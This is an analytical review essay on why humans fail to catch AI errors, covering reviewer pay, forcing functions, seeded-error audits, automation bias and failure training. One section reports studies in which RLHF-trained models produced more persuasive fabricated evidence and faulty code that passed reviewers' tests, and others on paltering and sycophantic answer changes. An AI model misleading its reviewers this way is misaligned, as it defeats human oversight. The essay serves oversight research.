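The employer has to pay this bonus on almost every output, because almost every output is correct. At a 1% error rate, it would pay about $332 per output for a check that costs the reviewer $2 and saves the employer $3. The check is worth doing, but the employer can't get it at a sensible price with this kind of contract.

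Yin and colleagues prove that when pay is linear in accuracy, the average payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/(error rate), and they treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case. Under more elaborate schemes, such as a large bonus for a long run of correct outputs, the minimum payment still grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero, though possibly much more slowly. For a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, the general lower bound on payment rises by only half when the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. Pay based on random spot checks of real outputs has the same weakness as other accuracy pay, since most sampled outputs would have been correct whether or not the reviewer looked at them.

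According to Wharton, a rational employer may respond by delaying the adoption of better AI, letting the AI work alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. In the example, letting the AI work alone is the right choice at a 0.1% error rate if only the employer's loss counts. Wharton also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. If an assistant with a 1% error rate made all its errors in a recognisable tenth of cases, the error rate there would be 10%, and reviewers could concentrate on those cases.

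The steep rise in cost depends on strong assumptions. Yin and colleagues assume that pay can't fall below zero, which rules out fines. If the employer could fine the reviewer $333 for each missed error at a 1% error rate, a payment of about $3.33 per output would cover the effort and the expected fines. Lawsuits and dismissal work a little like fines, although few employees could withstand many of them. The model also assumes that the employer pays based only on the finished output. Most software could record what the AI originally proposed, which would let the employer pay for corrections instead. A bonus of $333 for each confirmed correction would cost only about $2 per output on average. It would be difficult, though, to find out which corrections were right and to keep reviewers interested in a bonus that most would rarely receive.

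In the model, reviewers also care only about money and effort. But a radiologist who would be distressed to miss a tumour has a reason to check even if the hospital doesn't pay extra for it. Wharton states that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but the model can't support this claim because it leaves norms out.

### The recruiter experiment

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by Dell'Acqua, tested similar ideas on professional recruiters. Mollick's book made the experiment well known, but the full results are weaker than the book suggests.

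Dell'Acqua paid the 181 recruiters their usual hourly freelance rates, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They decided whether each applicant was above a certain level of mathematical ability. The applications were based on an international survey that had measured people's mathematical skills, so each decision had a right answer. The recruiters judged four applications alone and eight with their assigned AI, with feedback after each. The main results come from the last 32 applications, which they judged without feedback. The instructions included the accuracy of each recruiter's AI.

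| Adjusted averages | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI followed it more often and spent much less time per application than those with the 75%-accurate AI, which fits the theory. But recruiters with no AI spent about as little time as the 85% group, so the clearest effect is that the weaker AI made people take longer. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, the number of sections recruiters opened in each application, didn't differ significantly between the two AI groups.

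Accuracy differed by one percentage point between the 75% and 85% groups, and a gap that large would arise by chance about half the time (p = 0.52). On a second measure, which also accounted for recruiters' confidence, the group with the weaker AI did better, and the difference was borderline statistically significant (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

In the paper, recruiters with the better AI were slightly more accurate than those with no AI, although not significantly so. The claim in Mollick's book, excerpted on Big Think, that they did worse goes further than the paper. Recruiters with the weaker AI led the group without AI by about 3 percentage points in both the first and second halves of the 32 applications, although the book and the paper's abstract report that they improved as they went along.

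Collins points out that recruiters using the 85% AI were only 74% accurate, so the AI would have done much better without them. Collins also notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in more than the percentages. One had been performing "very well" with "a few" mistakes and the other "well" with "some" mistakes, so the wording may have affected how people behaved. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

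The paper doesn't report detection rates, but its figures for agreement and accuracy allow rough estimates. With the 85% accurate AI, recruiters seem to have caught about half of its errors but overruled about a fifth of its correct recommendations. Because correct recommendations were much more common, recruiters lost about 18 points of accuracy by overruling them and gained about 8 by catching errors. The same calculation for the 75% accurate AI gives a detection rate of about 95%, which is hard to believe for recruiters who were right 72% of the time on their own, so both estimates should be treated with caution.

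In Dell'Acqua's mathematical model, a person who makes the effort always decides correctly, and one who relies on the AI might not. In the experiment, by contrast, the recruiters' unaided judgment was less accurate than the AI's advice, and experience didn't solve this. The perfect AI raised accuracy by about 17 points among less experienced recruiters but only 11 among more experienced ones, who were apparently more inclined to overrule it. The study is decent evidence that people adjust their effort to how good they are told an AI is, but weak evidence that a better AI leads to worse decisions.

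### Making people think before they accept

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step in a procedure that makes people think at the moment of decision. The idea came from medicine, where examples include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". Such a step makes it harder to accept the AI's answer quickly, or adds thinking that people would otherwise skip, without teaching them about the AI.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran the original experiment with AI advice, showing 199 people pictures of meals and asking them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

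| Chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| On all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

With the forcing functions, people accepted the AI's wrong ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% when they saw the suggestion immediately. They still did much worse than people without AI when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy didn't improve, probably because people also became less willing to follow good advice. The averages imply that accuracy on questions where the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%, although Buçinca and colleagues don't report a test of this drop.

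The three forcing functions didn't differ significantly from one another, so the study doesn't show that requiring an answer first is better than a simple delay. People tended to give lower ratings to the designs they did best with when the AI was wrong. The benefit for the whole decision, including choosing a suitable replacement, was clear only among people who enjoy demanding mental work. That is a problem if the reviewers who most need the extra step benefit least from it.

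Modern assistants often produce a long draft, so requiring users to write a complete answer first would remove much of the reason for using them. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) therefore tested shorter prompts for users during AI-assisted writing. They had 214 people review AI-generated plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to consider what would happen if an important step changed or failed, a third did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

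People prompted to identify assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people prompted to consider what might go wrong accepted the most. Those two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group with no prompt. Wrongful rejection of sound drafts didn't differ significantly between groups. The experiment supports choosing the assumptions prompt over the other, but it doesn't show that either prompt improved error detection or reduced acceptance of correct work compared with no prompt.

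A further analysis, adjusted for differences between people and tasks, conflicts with the raw results. It associates the assumptions prompt with *less* accurate feedback than no prompt, with 55% lower odds of an accurate answer. It also reverses the raw order of all four groups and finds tasks with errors easier, rather than harder, than those without. This pattern would make sense if the researchers had accidentally coded the outcome backwards, in which case the adjusted result would favour the assumptions prompt. Participants thought the "what if" prompt was more helpful, so their opinions would be a poor way to choose between the two prompts.

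### Paying for care

Paying reviewers for accuracy makes them share the loss from a missed error. Researchers have also tried to influence effort through accountability for airline pilots and accuracy signals for physicians. Holstein and colleagues cite an earlier study, without AI, in which rewards for performance led people to examine more information and choose more accurately than random rewards did. They also cite research finding that performance pay improves quality only on tasks where extra effort makes a difference.

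Their own experiment tested a bonus for working independently. In it, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs, each shown with an AI's suggestion and confidence level. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they chose to solve the problem themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they solved it themselves when the AI was not very confident.

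| | Pay for accuracy | Bonus on every image | Bonus when AI is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying the problem | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Correct, on images people classify better than the AI | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| Correct, on images the AI classifies better | 81% | 84% | 87% |
| Correct, on all images | 64% | 63% | 65% |

All three groups earned money for accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether paying for accuracy by itself raises detection or lowers acceptance of correct advice. Both bonuses sharply reduced acceptance of the AI's answer, including on images where the AI was more accurate than people. But much of this reduction didn't reflect independent judgment, because people had already seen the AI's answer, and many chose to "solve" the problem and then entered the same answer to collect the bonus. This happened 45% of the time with a bonus on every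 image, compared with 17% without bonuses.

Only the targeted bonus seemed to improve performance on images where people could correct the AI. Holstein and colleagues report its gains as statistically significant, but the effect sizes are 0.25 on those images and 0.09 overall. With 60 people per group, differences that small would ordinarily be hard to distinguish from chance. The fall in acceptance is much larger and more convincing. People offered the targeted bonus also finished about 24 images instead of 25 and reported more mental strain.

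Yin and colleagues propose audits with seeded errors, so that the reward for checking doesn't depend on the AI's own error rate. The employer replaces some AI outputs, say 5%, with wrong ones and pays the reviewer a bonus for each seeded error corrected. If a check costs $2 and catches 60% of errors, a bonus of about $67 makes checking worthwhile however rarely the AI fails. The bonuses average about $2 per output, on top of the cost of preparing the errors. The reviewer mustn't be able to tell seeded errors from real ones without doing the check, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes.

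The evidence for this scheme consists of proofs and simulations in which workers respond exactly as the model predicts. Detection rises in the model, but its reviewers never reject correct outputs, so it can't show whether real reviewers would reject more of them. They might, because they would see errors in about 6% of outputs instead of 1%, and extra targets in the simulated breast-screening experiment nearly tripled false alarms. An employer also needs to decide whether the checks are worth the money. At an error rate of one in 1,000, the audit would lead people to spend $2 on a check that saves the employer 30 cents, which makes sense only if the employer also counts the patient's loss.

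## Why errors from more capable systems can be harder to recognise

Bonuses and audits can get a reviewer to examine an output carefully, but the reviewer may still not see what is wrong with it. As an assistant improves, its errors become rarer, and the remaining ones may also be harder to recognise. Harder errors reduce the reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones (discrimination, or d′). Rarer errors need not affect that ability, though they do change how suspicious the reviewer should be.

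### When the reviewer and the AI disagree

Suppose a reviewer judges questions with two possible answers, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture, and is right 80% of the time. An AI answers the same questions. Assume for now that the two make their mistakes independently, so the reviewer is right 80% of the time whether or not the AI is. With only two answers available, they disagree exactly when one of them is wrong. The chance that it is the AI is

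(AI wrong × reviewer right) / (AI wrong × reviewer right + AI right × reviewer wrong)

If the AI is 95% accurate, this is (0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.04 / 0.23, or about 17%.

| AI's accuracy | AI wrong, reviewer right (per thousand) | AI right, reviewer wrong (per thousand) | Disagreements in which the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 95% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
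| 99% | 8 | 198 | 4% |

The reviewer is equally accurate in every row, so a disagreement always multiplies the odds that the AI is wrong by four (0.80/0.20). Before the disagreement, those odds are 1 to 4 in the top row and 1 to 99 in the bottom one. A reviewer who overrode the 99% accurate AI at every disagreement would correct 8 errors and introduce 198, lowering accuracy to the reviewer's 80%.

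So a reviewer needs more evidence than their own first opinion to justify overriding a very accurate AI. Disagreement is still a decent reason to look again, because the 206 disagreements with the 99% accurate AI include 8 of its 10 errors. If objecting only means ordering another test, it is worth objecting every time the two disagree, as long as a missed error is at least 25 times as harmful as an unnecessary test.

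### When the errors are also harder

The independence assumption probably overstates how well the reviewer catches the AI's errors. A faint fracture is hard for both software and people to see, and as an AI improves, its obvious mistakes may be the first to disappear. In the next table, the AI is still 99% accurate and the reviewer is still 80% accurate overall, but the reviewer's accuracy varies on the 10 questions in every thousand that the AI gets wrong.

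| Reviewer's accuracy where the AI is wrong | AI errors the reviewer disagrees with (of 10) | Correct answers the reviewer disagrees with (of 990) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5 | 199.5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 8 | 198 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 5 | 195 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2 | 192 | 0.0 |

Errors are equally rare in all four rows, so the fall in d′ comes entirely from difficulty. In the bottom row, the reviewer disagrees about as often when the AI is right as when it is wrong, so their disagreement doesn't indicate an error. Telling this reviewer the AI's true error rate or instructing them to object more often wouldn't help.

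Agreement between the reviewer and the AI is also less reassuring when they tend to err on the same cases. If their mistakes are independent, the AI is wrong in 2 of the 794 cases on which they agree. If the reviewer is right on only half of the cases the AI gets wrong, the AI is wrong in 5 of the 800 cases on which they agree. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists mistakenly treat their own information and the AI's prediction as statistically independent. The radiologists also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and on average the predictions didn't improve their performance.

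### Evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewer's answer

A reviewer can sometimes draw on evidence that the AI lacks. If the software flags a spot on a lung scan, but the radiologist has a scan from eight years ago that shows the same spot unchanged, the spot is much less likely to be cancer, however accurate the software usually is on single scans. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, contextual information improved radiologists' performance. Reviewers lose this advantage once the AI has the same records, and developers have good reason to supply them.

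Some checks work even when the reviewer couldn't have produced the answer. A person who can't solve an equation can substitute the proposed solution and see whether it fits. A computer can check a formal proof step by step, although someone still has to confirm that the theorem is the intended one. Much professional work has no such test, and programmers' tests may miss a defect in code. Model-written critiques and debate between AI systems are attempts to fill this gap.

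Asking the same question in different words is a weaker check, but almost anyone can do it. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 21 models on reworded questions, including a set of school-level maths problems. For the median model, at least one rewording led to a correct answer on 64% of the maths problems it originally got wrong, and to a wrong answer on 18% of those it originally got right. A reviewer who treated any change of answer as a warning would therefore catch at least 64% of the errors and wrongly flag 18% of the correct answers, a d′ of about 1.3 or more. Because the median model got 94% of the problems right, roughly three quarters of the warnings would be false alarms.

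Simply challenging the assistant is less useful. According to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed between 4% and 11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?", although the question carries no information about the problem. The paper suggests that training on human approval has taught models to treat a challenge as a sign of error. If so, an assistant that changes its answer may be responding only to the reviewer's doubt.

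Even an expert's answer key can be unreliable for very hard questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of extremely difficult questions, and found that 16 of the official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. The sample included only questions that need several steps of reasoning, so the error rate may be lower in the rest of the exam. But anyone who used those 16 answers to train or test reviewers would be teaching them to reject correct work.

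### Wrong answers that persuade

The calculations above assume that the reviewer reaches an answer independently. Most reviewers see the AI's answer first, often with an argument for it, and the presentation can affect their judgment. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating model output relied heavily on its length, formality and number of citations. Those cues may help somewhat when careless work also looks careless, but they are much less useful when a model writes right and wrong answers in the same polished style.

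The best-known experiment on persuasive errors dates from 2024, and later criticism has seriously weakened it. The experiment concerns *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and developers train the model to produce outputs that people would rate highly. If people rate some wrong answers highly, this training rewards those answers too.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program. The students could run the programs and write their own tests. For the passages, the researchers trained models with two automatic stand-ins for human ratings, one based on judgments of the same kind of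 task and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, the stand-in was passing the two simplest tests.

| Wrong outputs that people approved | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific ratings | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely changed how often the models were right. The trained models' fabricated evidence was more convincing, and their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. Harder questions can't explain the increase in approval, because the approval rates cover only questions that both versions got wrong. Less effort can't explain it either, because the students spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

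However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and reported major bugs. They concluded that these bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to exploiting flaws in the reward. After fixing the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can reward misleading output, but the percentages in the table are not good evidence of what ordinary RLHF does. At most, the percentages show that people can work just as hard at checking more misleading outputs and still miss more errors.

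*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some separate support for the general concern. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of a model's responses the top rating, but misleading language also became more common, including paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. On political questions, the various forms of misleading language increased modestly, by about 4% to 10%. These figures describe how the model wrote, so they don't establish that reviewers missed more errors.

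### Explanations that fail to expose an error

In principle, an AI's explanation could help a reviewer who doesn't know the right answer. If the reason it gives is absurd, even a plausible conclusion deserves less trust.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians reviewed descriptions, chest X-rays and test results for patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They first assessed two patients without AI, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half also saw heatmaps showing which areas of the X-ray had most influenced the model.

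| Clinicians' accuracy | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | n/a |
| Standard AI | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased AI | 61.7% | 63.9% |

One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or older. Its heatmap highlighted areas outside the lungs that showed signs of age, such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had designed the explanations to be obvious and was surprised that they didn't help clinicians.

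The heatmaps' apparent gain of 2.3 points with the biased AI was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so heatmaps could still undo more than half of the damage the biased AI did. The evidence for that damage is much clearer. The damage came mainly from lower specificity, meaning clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have. Those are mostly commission errors, since the clinicians had the X-ray and the patient's history in front of them.

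Some of the clinicians may not have understood what the heatmaps implied. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two thirds of the participants didn't know AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. Heatmaps also show where a model found its evidence but not why that evidence mattered. A later review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a similarly small benefit from heatmaps among 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. An AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

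Jabbour's study is evidence that bad advice can mislead professionals even when they can see what it is based on. But the biased models in the study were worse than the standard one, so it doesn't show that better models make more convincing mistakes.

### Deference to an AI label

People can also leave an error uncorrected when they have everything they need to recognise it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers one piece of student work each, graded 5 out of 10. A checklist marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect, so the fair grade was easy to work out. For some teachers the fair grade was 8, making the 5 harsh, and for the others it was 2, making the 5 lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI system had, and asked them all what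 grade the work deserved.

| Average distance from the fair grade | Colleague's grade | AI's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh grade (3 points too low) | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Lenient grade (3 points too high) | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Adjusted for differences between the teachers, the distance for harsh grades was 0.3 points (22%) larger under the AI label. The raw averages differ by 0.2 points (about 14%). For lenient grades, the label made no significant difference.

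The label seems to have mattered less than the presence of a wrong grade. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points from the fair grade, so on average around half of the error or more remained, whoever had supposedly made it. Some of the remaining error may reflect disagreement about which grade was fair, as several teachers commented that they consider illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances when they grade.

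Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to a belief that a harsh AI is competent. That explanation is doubtful, because teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both the harsh and the lenient versions. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* emphasises that younger, more highly educated and more technologically confident teachers deferred most to harsh AI grades. Goulas and colleagues are more cautious, because the confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap. Still, the results give no reason to assume that people comfortable with technology will be better reviewers.

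### Mistakes that people find easy

Capable models still make errors that nearly anyone could recognise. In November 2026, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark of such errors (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It tested 18 models on 544 prompts that are easy for people. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture without steam rising from them, and in another it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

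The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a prompt, their average fell to 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. These figures overstate how often the models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers built the benchmark from prompts that at least one model had already failed.

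For tasks like these, the disagreement calculation favours the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer counts mugs correctly 99% of the time and the AI 97% of the time, again with independent mistakes. The AI is then wrong in about 75% of disagreements, so the reviewer should usually overrule it. But the reviewer has to look at the picture and count before they can disagree. Kelly and colleagues point out that recent models have also contributed to formally verified work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A reviewer might understandably not check the counting of a system that capable.

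Because the models are inconsistent, a reviewer who sees one correct answer cannot safely assume that the model will answer a nearly identical question correctly. But reviewers can also use this inconsistency to find errors, since running the same prompt several times may produce conflicting answers.

A mistake on an easy task might also be a useful warning if it made people more careful with the rest of the assistant's work. Anthis and colleagues tested something close to this in their diagram experiment, in which 577 people bid to use an AI tool after watching it succeed and fail. The researchers placed the tool's failures on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. The average bids, 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, did not differ significantly.

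People's general expectations of AI's usefulness fell more after failures on easy tasks than on hard ones, and two earlier studies cited by Anthis and colleagues found that mistakes on easy tasks make people judge an AI as less accurate. So people probably notice these mistakes, even if this barely affects whether they use the tool. It also isn't obvious that such a mistake should make people check everything more carefully, because a model that miscounts mugs may well miscount objects in the next picture but still be very reliable at algebra.

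## Telling people about failures compared with letting them experience failures

The bids in the diagram experiment are a poor measure of how carefully people would check the AI tool's work. Psychologists in Berlin measured checking directly in a series of experiments on an automated aid. They warned participants that the aid could fail, then let only some of them see it fail.

### The Berlin simulator

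The participants supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft, in a program called AutoCAMS. The system normally kept oxygen, pressure, temperature and other values in range by itself, but now and then a valve leaked or a sensor broke. An aid called AFIRA then raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a series of actions. The participant could accept the diagnosis and order a repair, which took a minute and worked only if the diagnosis was right.

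Participants could also check AFIRA's diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of the last four minutes. Each reading stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it and disappeared after 10 seconds, so the researchers had a record of every reading each person looked at. Participants also had to divide their attention between this work and two side tasks, writing down one reading every minute and clicking on a symbol whenever it appeared.

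To measure complacency about diagnoses, the researchers worked out which readings a person would need in order to verify each one. They then calculated

verification score = relevant readings opened before ordering the repair / all relevant readings

If a diagnosis needs four readings and the participant opens three, the score is 0.75. The measure of complacency about alarms is the number of readings the participant opened per minute in the two minutes before a fault, while AFIRA showed nothing wrong.

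Most studies of complacency have no such standard, although complete checking isn't always worth the effort.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people use the simulator and exposed some of them to a few failures during training. Those people later verified AFIRA's diagnoses more thoroughly, but the training didn't eliminate complacency. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of participants in that experiment, about five people, followed a wrong diagnosis. That is too few to show whether the training also prevented such commission errors.

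### Missed alarms and wrong diagnoses

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested training with a different failure, the missed alarm, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who didn't follow the procedure. The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults without AFIRA. On another day, they were warned that AFIRA could fail and that they should cross-check it, then practised with it for an hour.

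Ten faults occurred during that hour. AFIRA raised the alarm for all ten with half the students and missed two with the others. The experimenter gave this second group feedback every 20 minutes on how well they had detected faults. AFIRA's diagnoses during practice were correct for both groups.

The students then worked for 100 minutes and faced 14 more faults. AFIRA raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

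| | Told about failures | Told, and experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while AFIRA showed no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

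The difference at the first missed alarm is very large for an hour of practice, even allowing for groups of only about a dozen, but it had nearly vanished by the second. The other students apparently learned much the same lesson from one failure on the job, so the main benefit of the training was that people didn't have to learn it from a real failure. That benefit matters much more if the first failure could kill someone than if it only causes rework.

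The training did not measurably reduce commission errors. Every student had seen AFIRA fail to raise two alarms before it gave its wrong diagnosis, and most had noticed at least one of those faults. About three quarters of them still followed the diagnosis.

One explanation is that the students learned how reliable each of AFIRA's functions was. During practice, students in the experience group saw it miss two faults, but whenever it named a fault, it was right. The misses gave them good reason to watch the gauges more closely when AFIRA was silent, but no new reason to doubt its diagnoses. Researchers who study warning systems similarly distinguish *reliance*, which means taking no precautions while the system is silent, from *compliance*, which means acting when it gives a warning.

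The two kinds of checking are also different habits. To catch a missed alarm, a person has to look around when nothing seems to be happening. To catch a wrong diagnosis, they have to open particular readings just after an alarm, when they probably want to get on with the repair. Students who did little of one kind of checking were not noticeably more likely to neglect the other.

Bahner and colleagues describe the reverse pattern in earlier work by the same group. In that work, people who experienced wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely between alarms. They also cite an older study by Muir and Moray in which distrust spread from one function of a system to another, so the effects of failure training may not always be this specific. The experiment had 23 students, so it could easily have failed to detect a small carry-over.

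Sauer and colleagues later tested whether such training survives a delay. They trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a similar simulation. The automation was fully reliable for some, gave wrong diagnoses to others, and missed faults for the rest. A week later, everyone completed a three-hour test with both kinds of failure. People who had trained with missed faults showed very high automation bias when the system gave a wrong diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses caused far more automation bias errors than missed faults did. The differences in trust that the training had produced disappeared during the test.

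The result is further evidence that practice with one kind of failure offers little protection against another. It also raises the possibility that such practice could make people trust the AI more in other situations. A radiologist who trained only on scans where the software missed a tumour might become good at searching unmarked areas, but also come to believe that the marks are reliable.

Bahner and colleagues recommend that training cover every function of a system and the failures associated with each. This is practical for AFIRA, which had two relevant functions. It is much harder for an assistant that drafts letters, writes code and summarises case law, because nobody has a complete list of the ways it can fail.

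### How long one failure keeps people careful

Manzey and colleagues used the simulator again to study what happens as an aid builds a good record. They gave 88 engineering students a version of AFIRA that made the repair itself once the student confirmed its diagnosis. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), an earlier report of the same experiment, adds that the students were told AFIRA was highly but not perfectly reliable and that they should always cross-check it.

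For half the students, AFIRA's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. It then gave everyone either 5 correct diagnoses, over about half an hour, or 20, over about two hours. Finally, it gave everyone a wrong diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
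| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

A single early failure raised the detection rate from about 80% to 95%. Manzey and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant (p < 0.03), but an exact test, which is better suited to such small counts, gives p ≈ 0.05. The early failure reduced automation bias but did not prevent it, which is consistent with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review that Manzey co-wrote.

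Nearly all of the benefit came from the students who worked for half an hour. Among those who worked for two hours, the difference was one person. The length of reliable service had no significant effect on commission errors, so the contrast between the half-hour and two-hour students may be due to chance. Still, the error counts are only weak evidence that the benefit lasts.

The records of checking are better evidence. Over the two hours, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for those who hadn't, and the gap did not narrow significantly. Their trust fell sharply after the early failure, was still low after five correct diagnoses, and recovered after about 20. A trainer who relied on a trust questionnaire at that point would have concluded that the effect had worn off, even though the students were still checking almost everything.

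Two hours is still very short compared with the months or years a professional might spend with an assistant, as Manzey and colleagues acknowledge. The lesson may also fade faster in other work, since a visible failure seems to make programmers more careful only briefly.

The experiment also revealed a problem that more checking might not solve. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, 5 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. When the researchers immediately stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown, 4 of the 5 couldn't correctly say. Three reported a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much lower. Of the 77 students who caught the error, only 4 had trouble recalling what they had checked.

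Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing", and they found signs of it in an earlier experiment, where 11 of the 18 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened all the necessary readings. People who caught the error spent much longer than usual on readings that didn't fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no extra time on them. So if a hospital or software company logs which files its reviewers open, the log could look reassuring even when the reviewers are no longer absorbing what they read. In the 88-student experiment, the early failure led people to open more readings, but they didn't take significantly longer before accepting a diagnosis.

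### General warnings

The Berlin researchers warned all their participants, so their experiments show what experiencing failures adds to a warning, but not the effect of a warning alone. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) compared people who received a warning with people who didn't.

In the first experiment, 175 university students pretended to be clinicians diagnosing an invented disease. They had to judge whether each tissue sample contained more dark or more light cells. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and was wrong on the 10 that had 40% dark and 60% light cells. One group read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third received no figure.

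On the samples the AI got wrong, the "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors than the group given no figure, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted work. The students given no figure followed more of the AI's mistakes as they went on, while the warned students stayed about as careful as they had been at the start. The warning seems to have worked mainly by preventing this increase. The effect was modest and accounted for about 4% of the variation in errors.

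Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise an AI's risk of error than its accuracy. The evidence for this is weak. Only the "20% wrong" message did significantly better than no information, but its results didn't differ significantly from those of the message about accuracy.

The warning also may not have taught people anything about the AI's reliability. The AI was wrong 17% of the time. After the task, the other two groups guessed 27% and 35%, while the uninformed students guessed 22%. Their guess was the closest, yet they followed the AI's mistakes more than the others did. Perhaps the messages made people more willing to rely on what they saw, which was enough in a task where the evidence was plainly visible.

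In a second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning that AI can make mistakes and be biased also made people less likely to repeat the AI's errors when they later worked without the AI. In a third experiment, people who had both the warning and the AI still made more errors than people who classified the samples without AI. Whether the AI's mistakes were false positives or false negatives made no significant difference.

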